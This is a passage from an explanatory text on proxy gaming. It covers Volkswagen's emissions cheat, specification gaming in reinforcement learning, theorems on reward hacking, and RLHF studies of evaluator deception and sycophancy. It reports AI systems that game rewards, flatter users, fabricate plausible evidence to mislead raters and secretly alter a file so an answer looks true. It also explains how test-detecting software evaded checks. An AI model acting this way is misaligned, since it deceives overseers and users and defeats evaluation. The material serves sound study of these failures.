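From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed regulators' laboratory tests but exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage health, on the road. The test results gave regulators no sign of the problem, much as the two marks gave none to the teacher with an incomplete list of loopholes. The target, V, was low NOx emissions in ordinary driving, and the proxy signal, S, was the laboratory test result.

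During the test, the car follows a published pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, for about half an hour while instruments measure its exhaust. If the car fails, the manufacturer gets no certificate and cannot sell it. The NOx limit had also become much stricter. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the older standard for diesel cars allowed 1.25 grams per mile, while the one that applied to the Volkswagen Jetta allowed 0.07, though the EPA warns that other rule changes make the two hard to compare directly.

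### Two ways to pass

The fullest account of the company's decision is the Statement of Facts that Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that they could not produce one that both met the new emissions limit and attracted enough customers. Meeting the limit would therefore have meant losing sales as well as spending money on parts.

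Controlling a diesel engine's NOx emissions makes the car more expensive or less convenient to run. A lean NOx trap stores the gases and has to be cleared regularly with a burst of fuel-rich exhaust, which uses extra fuel. Another device injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and the driver or a garage has to refill its tank. According to the Statement of Facts, controlling NOx in the larger 3.0-litre engine without cheating would have used more urea, so the car would have needed a bigger tank and had a smaller boot, or gone in for service more often. Either would have made it harder to sell. CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University, describes the manufacturer's problem as a balance between emissions, running costs, engine costs and warranty claims.

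Volkswagen carried out the arbitrage with software that compared how the car was being driven with the published test patterns. If they matched, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a mode with much weaker emissions control. An EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists inputs such as barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The software lowered the laboratory result without changing emissions on the road, so it meets the criterion for arbitrage that holds the target fixed.

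The exhaust was clean in the laboratory and the instruments measured it correctly, whereas the dog with the wristband produced a false reading. The mistake was to assume that the car would run the same way outside the laboratory, so a more accurate instrument in the same laboratory would not have corrected it. Evaluators face the same difficulty with AI agents that work out which test they are taking.

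Volkswagen's engineers knew they were building software to cheat the emissions test. They borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they absolutely could not use it in its existing form. Others objected that autumn. In November, after a briefing on the software, a supervisor decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

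The cheat took years of skilled work, but this hurt Volkswagen less than selling a less attractive car would have. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it was built to take. They rewrote the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

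### Three cars on the road

European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times as much NOx as European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, therefore commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars in America. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the study, were not looking for fraud. They put the study's funding at about $69,000.

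Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, two rented and one from a private owner. They checked all three for fault codes, then drove them around California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. The five routes covered motorway, city and mountain driving, but only one car completed all five. They also drove that car about 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, put two of the cars through the standard test in its own laboratory.

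Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst performers as Volkswagens, and Scientific American lists the three cars as a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The table gives the cars' average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043.

| Test | Volkswagen with NOx trap | Volkswagen with urea | BMW with urea |
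|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, standard cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Los Angeles, motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles, city | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego, city | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco, city | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Thompson and colleagues found that on the road the first Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the second by a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars were well below the limit in the laboratory. The Los Angeles city route is especially informative because it closely follows the streets on which engineers based the standard laboratory cycle. On that route, the first car emitted 45 times as much as in the laboratory and the second about 50 times as much.

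Faulty equipment cannot explain a difference this large. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments, its NOx readings for a whole test were slightly too low, but within 20% of the laboratory's. The road tests also favoured the cars by starting with a warm engine, whereas the standard cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are highest. On some runs the first Volkswagen was burning soot out of its particle filter, which raises NOx, but it still emitted between about 10 and 32 times the limit on the same routes when it was not burning soot.

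However, high emissions on the road do not prove that a manufacturer cheated. The BMW was close to the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons why the second Volkswagen might have done worse than the BMW, including a catalyst that was too small and a setting that saved urea. They also cautioned against generalising from three cars. The study found a large gap between signal and target but did not identify the software that caused it.

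### From the gap to the penalty

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. CARB and the EPA spent the next year and a half asking the company to explain them. The company's representatives blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs without disclosing the software. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee, against his superiors' instructions, told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Two weeks later, Volkswagen formally admitted using a "defeat device", the legal term for such software.

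EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000. Those with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx, and those with the 3.0-litre engine up to nine times. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, or about $7,300 a car. Two earlier settlements, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, dealt with the cars on the road and the environmental harm. They bring the total to $20 billion, or about $34,000 a car.

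### Adding risk to route cost

The dog owner's calculation included the chance of a spot check, and Volkswagen's case gives a reason to write that part out. Let c be the direct price of the cheat, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. The expected cost of the arbitrage route is then

C(arb) = c + pF.

As an invented example, suppose honest emissions control costs $300 a car, the cheating software costs $10 a car, and the penalty is $5,000 a car. If p is the probability of being caught, honest control is cheaper when 10 + 5,000p is more than 300, or when p is above 5.8%. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to 2.9%.

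A small annual risk can reach the threshold. If the chance of detection is 1% a year, the chance over six years is 5.9%. Every car with the same software also shares the risk, so a single discovery exposed Volkswagen's whole fleet, whereas one employee's dog can be caught without exposing anybody else's. Sharing the risk leaves the average cost per car unchanged but makes the possible outcomes far more extreme, which matters to a firm that fears ruin.

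An offender's ability to pay also limits the penalty. IAV, an engineering firm, pleaded guilty to joining the same conspiracy. In their *Plea Agreement*, the Justice Department and IAV agreed on a $35 million fine because the firm could not afford the minimum under the sentencing guidelines. If the carmaker in the example could pay only $2,000 a car, the chance of detection would have to exceed 14.5% for honesty to be cheaper than cheating, however large the official penalty.

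A penalty that deters a firm from cheating can also encourage it to keep hiding the cheating once it has started. Once the cars are on the road, confessing costs the full $5,000 a car, while staying silent costs, on average, $5,000 multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Even if confessing earns a 20% discount, silence is cheaper until the chance of detection reaches 80%. In April 2014, a few weeks after the road study reached Volkswagen, staff briefed a supervisor on the possible fines per car. The supervisors chose to conceal the cheating. Their choice fits this calculation, although the calculation leaves out the further charge of obstruction of justice that the cover-up led to.

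The Statement of Facts contains no evidence that anyone estimated p in 2006, and the manager's calculation may have differed from the firm's. The supervisor who approved the software in November 2006 left his post around April 2007, before the first cars went on sale. He could expect credit for a successful engine long before the company had to pay for the fraud.

People also have reasons that the formula omits. Some of the engineers objected because they thought the software was wrong, and all of them had legal duties. A training process has no career, conscience or legal duties, and a penalty affects it only if the designer includes that penalty in the score. Volkswagen's conduct is therefore poor evidence of how often such a process will take an arbitrage route. It does show that, whatever anyone's motives, a passing result can be worthless even when the instrument is accurate.

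### Which second measure helps

Besides the standard cycle, regulators already required laboratory tests with harder acceleration and with the air conditioning on. Manufacturers also had to retest cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year itself. The retests and the EPA's checks could detect a worn-out catalyst, but they revealed no problem because they took place on a dynamometer, where the software could recognise them. The cheat therefore improved the results of these checks as well as those of the standard test, just as the answer book raised both of the student's marks.

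Asking the manufacturer was no better a check, because it relied on the firm's honesty. In January 2015 CARB refused to certify the new 3.0-litre cars until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem found in cars with smaller engines. Audi employees gave a false assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

Road tests exposed the cheat because the software did not turn on full emissions control on the road. This second measure was useful because it was independent of the cheat, and a designer can judge that independence only by asking how a cheat might work. For example, Thompson and colleagues mention that European officials were considering two reforms, laboratory tests with random speed patterns and tests on the road. Random patterns would have defeated software that only compared the drive with a published speed pattern. But the steering wheel would still have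 stayed straight in the laboratory, so Volkswagen's later version might have recognised the test.

The EPA announced in September 2015 that it would add screening for defeat devices, and the 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with portable equipment. EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists the company's reports for 2017 and 2018. These tests come much closer to measuring the target, but the company knows when they will happen, so they lack the surprise that helped the West Virginia researchers. A future defeat device could also detect signs of a road test, such as the extra weight on board. The two Volkswagens in the original study each carried about 300 kg of people and equipment.

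## Systems that reach loopholes by trial and error

Volkswagen's engineers understood the emissions test and deliberately cheated it, but a process with no understanding of its task can also find a loophole if it tries many variants and keeps those that score well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions an electronic circuit that researchers evolved this way, in work published in 2002. The researchers wanted an oscillator, which produces its own regular signal, but the circuit instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers.

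### A boat, a claw and a chest X-ray

*Reinforcement learning* works on a similar principle, because it makes a behaviour more likely when reward follows it. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI reported a case in which a system trained this way steered a boat in a racing game. The goal was to finish the race, and the proxy signal was the game's points. The game also gave points for bonus items, so the boat earned points by going round in circles collecting them instead of following the track.

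A year later OpenAI reported on a simulated claw that had to grasp a ball. Its reward came from a model trained on the judgements of people who watched through a camera. The claw ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. This raised the proxy signal, which was approval of the picture, without achieving a grasp. Training had reinforced only positions that earned approval. A second camera to one side would have shown the gap between the claw and the ball. Skalse and colleagues describe the claw's behaviour as tricking the reward model, while *What is specification gaming?*, an online explainer, describes it as fooling the human evaluator. Both descriptions fit, because a reward model learns people's mistakes along with their preferences.

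The third case involves no reward. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The goal was to recognise pneumonia from the lungs in images from any hospital. The proxy signal was agreement with the diagnoses attached to the images from these two sources.

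The loophole was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A classifier that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore make a good guess about whether an image showed pneumonia without finding any disease.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A classifier trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana. The table compares this classifier with those trained on images from only one hospital.

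| Source of test images | Trained at NIH | Trained at Mount Sinai | Trained at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help when all the images come from the same hospital. In that case, the classifier trained at both hospitals did about as well as the one trained only at the hospital being tested. Its much higher score on the pooled images therefore probably owed a lot to telling the hospitals apart, and that score overstated how well it read lungs. It was still no worse than the other two classifiers. It scored higher than either of them on images from Indiana, although only 39 of those images showed pneumonia and the figures are uncertain.

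Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. This proves that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. A second, counterfactual experiment comes closer to showing that. It used artificial datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the classifier did about equally well on the pooled images and in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the pooled score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Zech and colleagues could not fully establish what else distinguished the hospitals.

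Whether this counts as arbitrage depends on the designer's goal. The hospital helps predict who has pneumonia in these two collections, so using it is reasonable if the goal is only to guess correctly within them. It becomes a loophole if the designer wants a classifier that relies on evidence in the lungs and works elsewhere.

### What effort means for a search process

Walking took the wristband employee time and made their feet sore, whereas a simulated boat can circle forever without tiring. For a search process, the effort of a route is the number of attempts needed to find it plus the amount of training needed to make the system use it often.

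Suppose that one in 1,000 of a language model's answers exploits a loophole, and that any such answer outscores all the rest. The designer uses *best-of-n selection*, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the draws are independent, selection returns an exploit with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each independent sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 1.6% with 16 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000. The model, the scorer and the loophole are the same in each case. A designer who tried the system with 16 samples would probably conclude that the scorer was sound.

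Selection starts over with each question, whereas training changes the odds for the next attempt. If each round of training doubles the odds of the exploit, the exploit goes from one answer in 1,000 to about half of all answers in ten rounds. If each round raises the odds by 10%, the same change takes 73 rounds. The growth rate depends on how far the exploit outscores the alternatives. An exploit that never comes up gets no reinforcement, even if it would have scored well.

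Partial rewards can make a complicated loophole easy to reach. If an exploit takes five steps, and each happens by chance one time in ten, the whole sequence occurs once in 100,000 attempts. If every step raises the score a little, training can make the first step common, then the second, and so on, with perhaps a few dozen attempts per step. Something similar may have happened with the boat, since hitting a bonus item raises the score immediately, while finishing a race takes a long run of good steering.

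For a system that searches by trial and error, "least effort" therefore has to mean whatever the search is likely to find soonest. An elaborate exploit that the search hits early will beat a simple one it never tries. An intended solution that turns up in one attempt in 20 will usually be found before the exploit, even if the exploit later replaces it. A language model that can reason about its own tests may find a loophole in far fewer attempts. Whether a trained model has reward as a goal is a separate question.

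### Training, selecting and prompting

Designers can optimise a language model by changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), by selecting among its answers, or by searching for a better prompt (the text that instructs it). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares how these methods encounter a scorer's mistakes. Its numerical example uses two faulty scorers and a model with only five possible answers.

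| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare answers, d and e, and scorer B overrates the most common one. Without selection, the average true quality is 0.31. Selecting with scorer A raises it to 0.68 at eight samples, mostly by returning more of answer c. With more samples, selection returns d and e more often. The average falls to 0.29 by 100 samples, lower than with no selection, and keeps falling towards 0.10. Scorer B cuts the average to 0.18 with only two samples, because the answer it overrates is already common.

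The paper represents weight training by a formula that can shift probability freely among the five answers. With scorer A, quality rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The paper represents prompt search by a formula that can shift probability only in one direction or its opposite, and only up to a limit. This restriction protects against the rare loophole in scorer A, where the method never concentrates on answer e and quality stops at 0.60. It doesn't protect against the common loophole in scorer B, where quality ends at 0.04.

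These formulas are stand-ins, chosen so that every figure can be calculated exactly, and they don't estimate how often real systems exploit a scorer. The paper does cite one case from production, in which an automatic search changed a prompt so that the model's explanations used vocabulary that an AI judge scored more highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

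Limiting how far optimisation can move a model from its original behaviour caps how much the scorer's average error can grow, provided the error always lies within a known range. But the paper shows that distance alone does not rank methods by risk. Suppose a model has three equally likely answers, all worthless, and the scorer wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A method that can only raise the second answer's probability from 33% to 40% exploits the error with a tiny change, while a method that can make the first answer much more likely changes the model far more without exploiting the error. One method is certain to be riskier than another only if it can make every change the other can and more, and even then its search may fail to find the worst exploit.

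The methods also differ in how long an exploit lasts. Selection leaves the model unchanged. Prompts and weights both carry an exploit to every later question, but people can read a prompt and cannot easily read weights. Designers often combine all three methods. A prompt then makes an exploit more common, selection favours it, and training on the selected answers builds it into the weights.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise

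Scorers A and B have obvious faults that a better proxy might avoid. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can be simpler than the true goal without ever being misleading. By their definition, given earlier, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above one that is truly better. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising its score never leads to a worse policy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because although it sometimes gives two plans the same score when one is better, it never scores the worse plan higher.

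The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten, gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, so a slightly lower chance of a clean attic is enough to rank the better robot lower.

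Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If random policies are available, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The same holds if only policies with nearly the best possible score are considered, or if policies can be only slightly random. If only finitely many policies are available, such as all those that never act randomly, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without treating them all as equally good. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

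The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a single misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a reward for washing dishes ranks washing them above neglecting them and solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

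### Why further optimisation can lower the true reward

A proxy can help for a while and then do damage, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation.

Suppose a policy is described by two quantities, x and y. The true reward is x + y, but the proxy is y alone. Neither quantity can be negative, and x + 2y cannot exceed 8. An optimiser starts at x = 4 and y = 1, where the true reward is 5. At first it can raise y without lowering x, and at (4, 2) the true reward is 6. That point is on the limit, so each further unit of y requires giving up two units of x. The optimiser keeps raising y until it reaches (0, 4), where the proxy is at its highest and the true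 reward has fallen to 4.

A slightly better proxy would have avoided this. With 0.6x + y, the optimiser turns the other way when it reaches the limit and ends at (8, 0), where the true reward is at its maximum of 8. The outcome changes at a weight of 0.5 on x. With a weight just below that, full optimisation still leads to the bad corner.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same picture fits reinforcement learning in general. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Every reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat sides. An optimiser moves in a straight line that raises the proxy until it reaches a side, then has to change direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, the first stretch raises both. After each turn, the true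 reward may start to fall. Like the theorem on hackability, the argument requires a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path upwards.

To see how often this happens, the researchers generated many small artificial environments and paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were drawn at random, we can't use this figure to estimate how often proxies fail in practice, but it shows that the fall is neither rare nor inevitable.

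The same geometry gives a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. The designer must specify the largest possible angle, θ, between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, the angle between the proxy, y, and the true reward, x + y, is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain is 1 on the way up and 0.45 along the limit, so the optimiser stops at (4, 2), just before the true reward begins to fall. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34, and the optimiser would continue to the end of the limit while the true reward fell.

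In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it is designed to prevent a fall under every true reward within the stated angle. With the better proxy, 0.6x + y, it would still stop at the limit, where the true reward is about 6.2, although continuing would raise it to 8.

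### How a weak optimiser can make use of a poor proxy

Stopping a search early helps only if the early part is beneficial. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that it can be, even when the proxy contains very little information about what the designer wants. The baseline is the best result an agent could expect if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. Several policies may share this expected result. The agent first chooses among them at random, then shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the random choice.

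Their theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, states that for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation together beat the baseline. Suppose that one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and that a proxy picks the right one 60% of the time. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. Choosing the proxy's pick 55% of the time raises the average to 0.51. This small step helps on average because the proxy is right more often than it is wrong.

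The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the tied policies differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them gains nothing. It shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Scorer B in the five-answer example is unsuitable because its scores are inversely related to true quality, so even slight pressure makes the answers worse. Restraint can help with a proxy like Scorer A.

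Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy must contain an enormous amount of information before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The result assumes that any particular outcome is hard to bring about and that an arbitrary objective usually leads to a bad result. Describing one good outcome is not enough, because it may be unattainable, and the agent then needs to know which other outcomes are acceptable. If even a capable agent could achieve any given outcome only one time in a million, the proxy needs roughly a million times as much information as it would if the agent could always achieve what it aimed for.

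Marklund and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how good one is gives no information about any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout can be expected to dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups of equal value, but they still treat the groups as independent and leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

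The bleak result also assumes an agent that fully understands its environment and maximises an objective that the designer fixed in advance. It does not cover cases where the designer keeps correcting the proxy as the agent acts, which Marklund and colleagues regard as a promising way to reduce the risk. They also note that a system that stops learning before release, as many AI systems do, is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

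## Assistants trained on human ratings

The simulated claw learned to hover in front of the ball because its reward was people's approval of a picture. Companies train chat assistants in much the same way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a reward model that predicts people's ratings of written answers.

Raters usually compare two answers and pick the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly assume that the chance of picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

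P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Developers adjust the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the longer one scores about 0.4 higher. The data don't include the raters' reasons, and further training rewards length whether or not it helps anyone.

The assistant's training signal is a proxy for a proxy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the correctness of an answer, the rating a hurried person gives it, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. If only the prediction is wrong, people can still see that the answer is bad, as they could when a summariser trained in 2017 on an automatic score wrote barely readable summaries. If the raters are wrong too, the people checking the model may make the same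 mistake.

### How an answer reaches its rating

In a causal graph of this process, the assistant's behaviour affects the rating, S, by two routes. The intended route runs from behaviour to the quality of the answer, V, then to the rater's belief about that quality, and then to the rating. The arbitrage route bypasses quality and runs directly from behaviour to the rater's belief, because a confident tone, extra length or a compliment can impress a rater without improving the answer.

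An assistant can also raise its ratings by means other than style. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about research on human evaluators, describes a model that answers a question and then, without the user seeing, alters a file to make the answer appear true.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues use such graphs in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* to look for an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea with a thought experiment in which an agent can choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects. If that choice would affect its score, the agent has an incentive to control the variable. A graph allows such an incentive whenever a path leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its reward. The rater's belief lies on a path like this, so an assistant trained on ratings may have an incentive to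 influence that belief.

This criterion does not distinguish informing a rater from misleading one. An assistant that gives a correct answer with a clear proof also earns its rating by influencing what the rater believes. To detect arbitrage, an investigator has to compare answers of equal quality and check whether their ratings differ.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues made roughly that comparison, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote programs, and each program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion weights each.

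For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model on them. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

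They then paid 35 people from a freelancing site to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes for each. The evaluators could earn more by judging correctly and did not know whether the work came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
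|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column is the closest to a test for arbitrage because it holds correctness constant, covering only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted these wrong answers far more often after training.

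The evaluators were at least as diligent as before. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness as a control, correctness improved and the model's remaining mistakes misled people much less often.

After training on the flawed rewards, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first check. The wrong programs also became more complex and harder to read.

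In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a longer post about the critique, they acknowledge that their evidence is "not comprehensive". A commenter on another post about the critique reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

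If the critics are right, the human measurements still show that a model can learn to mislead raters when its reward is badly flawed, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect or how often.

### Flattery

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

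Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some testers found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report. But OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style without specifically mentioning sycophancy, and it went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to different versions. The testers' unease was more independent evidence than these results. Like the thumbs-up reward, the A/B tests measured whether users liked the model in the short term, so they were a poor check on the reward because flattery could raise both.

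Flattery counts as arbitrage here because OpenAI wanted the assistant to be useful to people over time and used their immediate reactions as a proxy for that. Users who clicked thumbs-up may have sincerely liked what they read. If the company had wanted only to please them for a moment, flattery would have been an intended way to do so.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a March article in *Science* in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues also found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

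Comparisons with humans show that assistants are unusually agreeable, but not that ratings made them so. Experiments that change the training give better evidence about causes. A *Nature* article from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This is indirect evidence about RLHF, because warmth is only one of the things raters may reward.

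### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant, which accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

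OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without words for creatures such as goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher. Developers wanted playful writing but had unknowingly also rewarded mentions of these creatures.

The comparison controlled for the task but not for how playful the answers were. Mentioning a goblin may well make an answer more playful the first time, so some of the extra reward may have been for playfulness, the intended quality. Arbitrage is the better description when mentioning creatures raises the score without making the writing livelier. OpenAI does not report a measurement that separates these two effects.

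The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers in that style, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style. The company suggests a feedback loop in which training made these mentions more common, and developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training.

Removing the loophole therefore did not immediately stop the behaviour. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool. A counterfactual test that removes the reward has to include retraining if the model has already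 learned the habit. Otherwise the model may keep mentioning goblins at a high rate, and the reward may seem unrelated.

### Neglecting what the rating leaves out

Ratings can distort an assistant's behaviour even when nobody is fooled, just as paying for research can lead professors to neglect teaching. If raters never notice when an answer leaves out a useful warning, training does not reward including warnings, and they may become rarer. This neglect differs from flattery, which fakes a quality the answer lacks.

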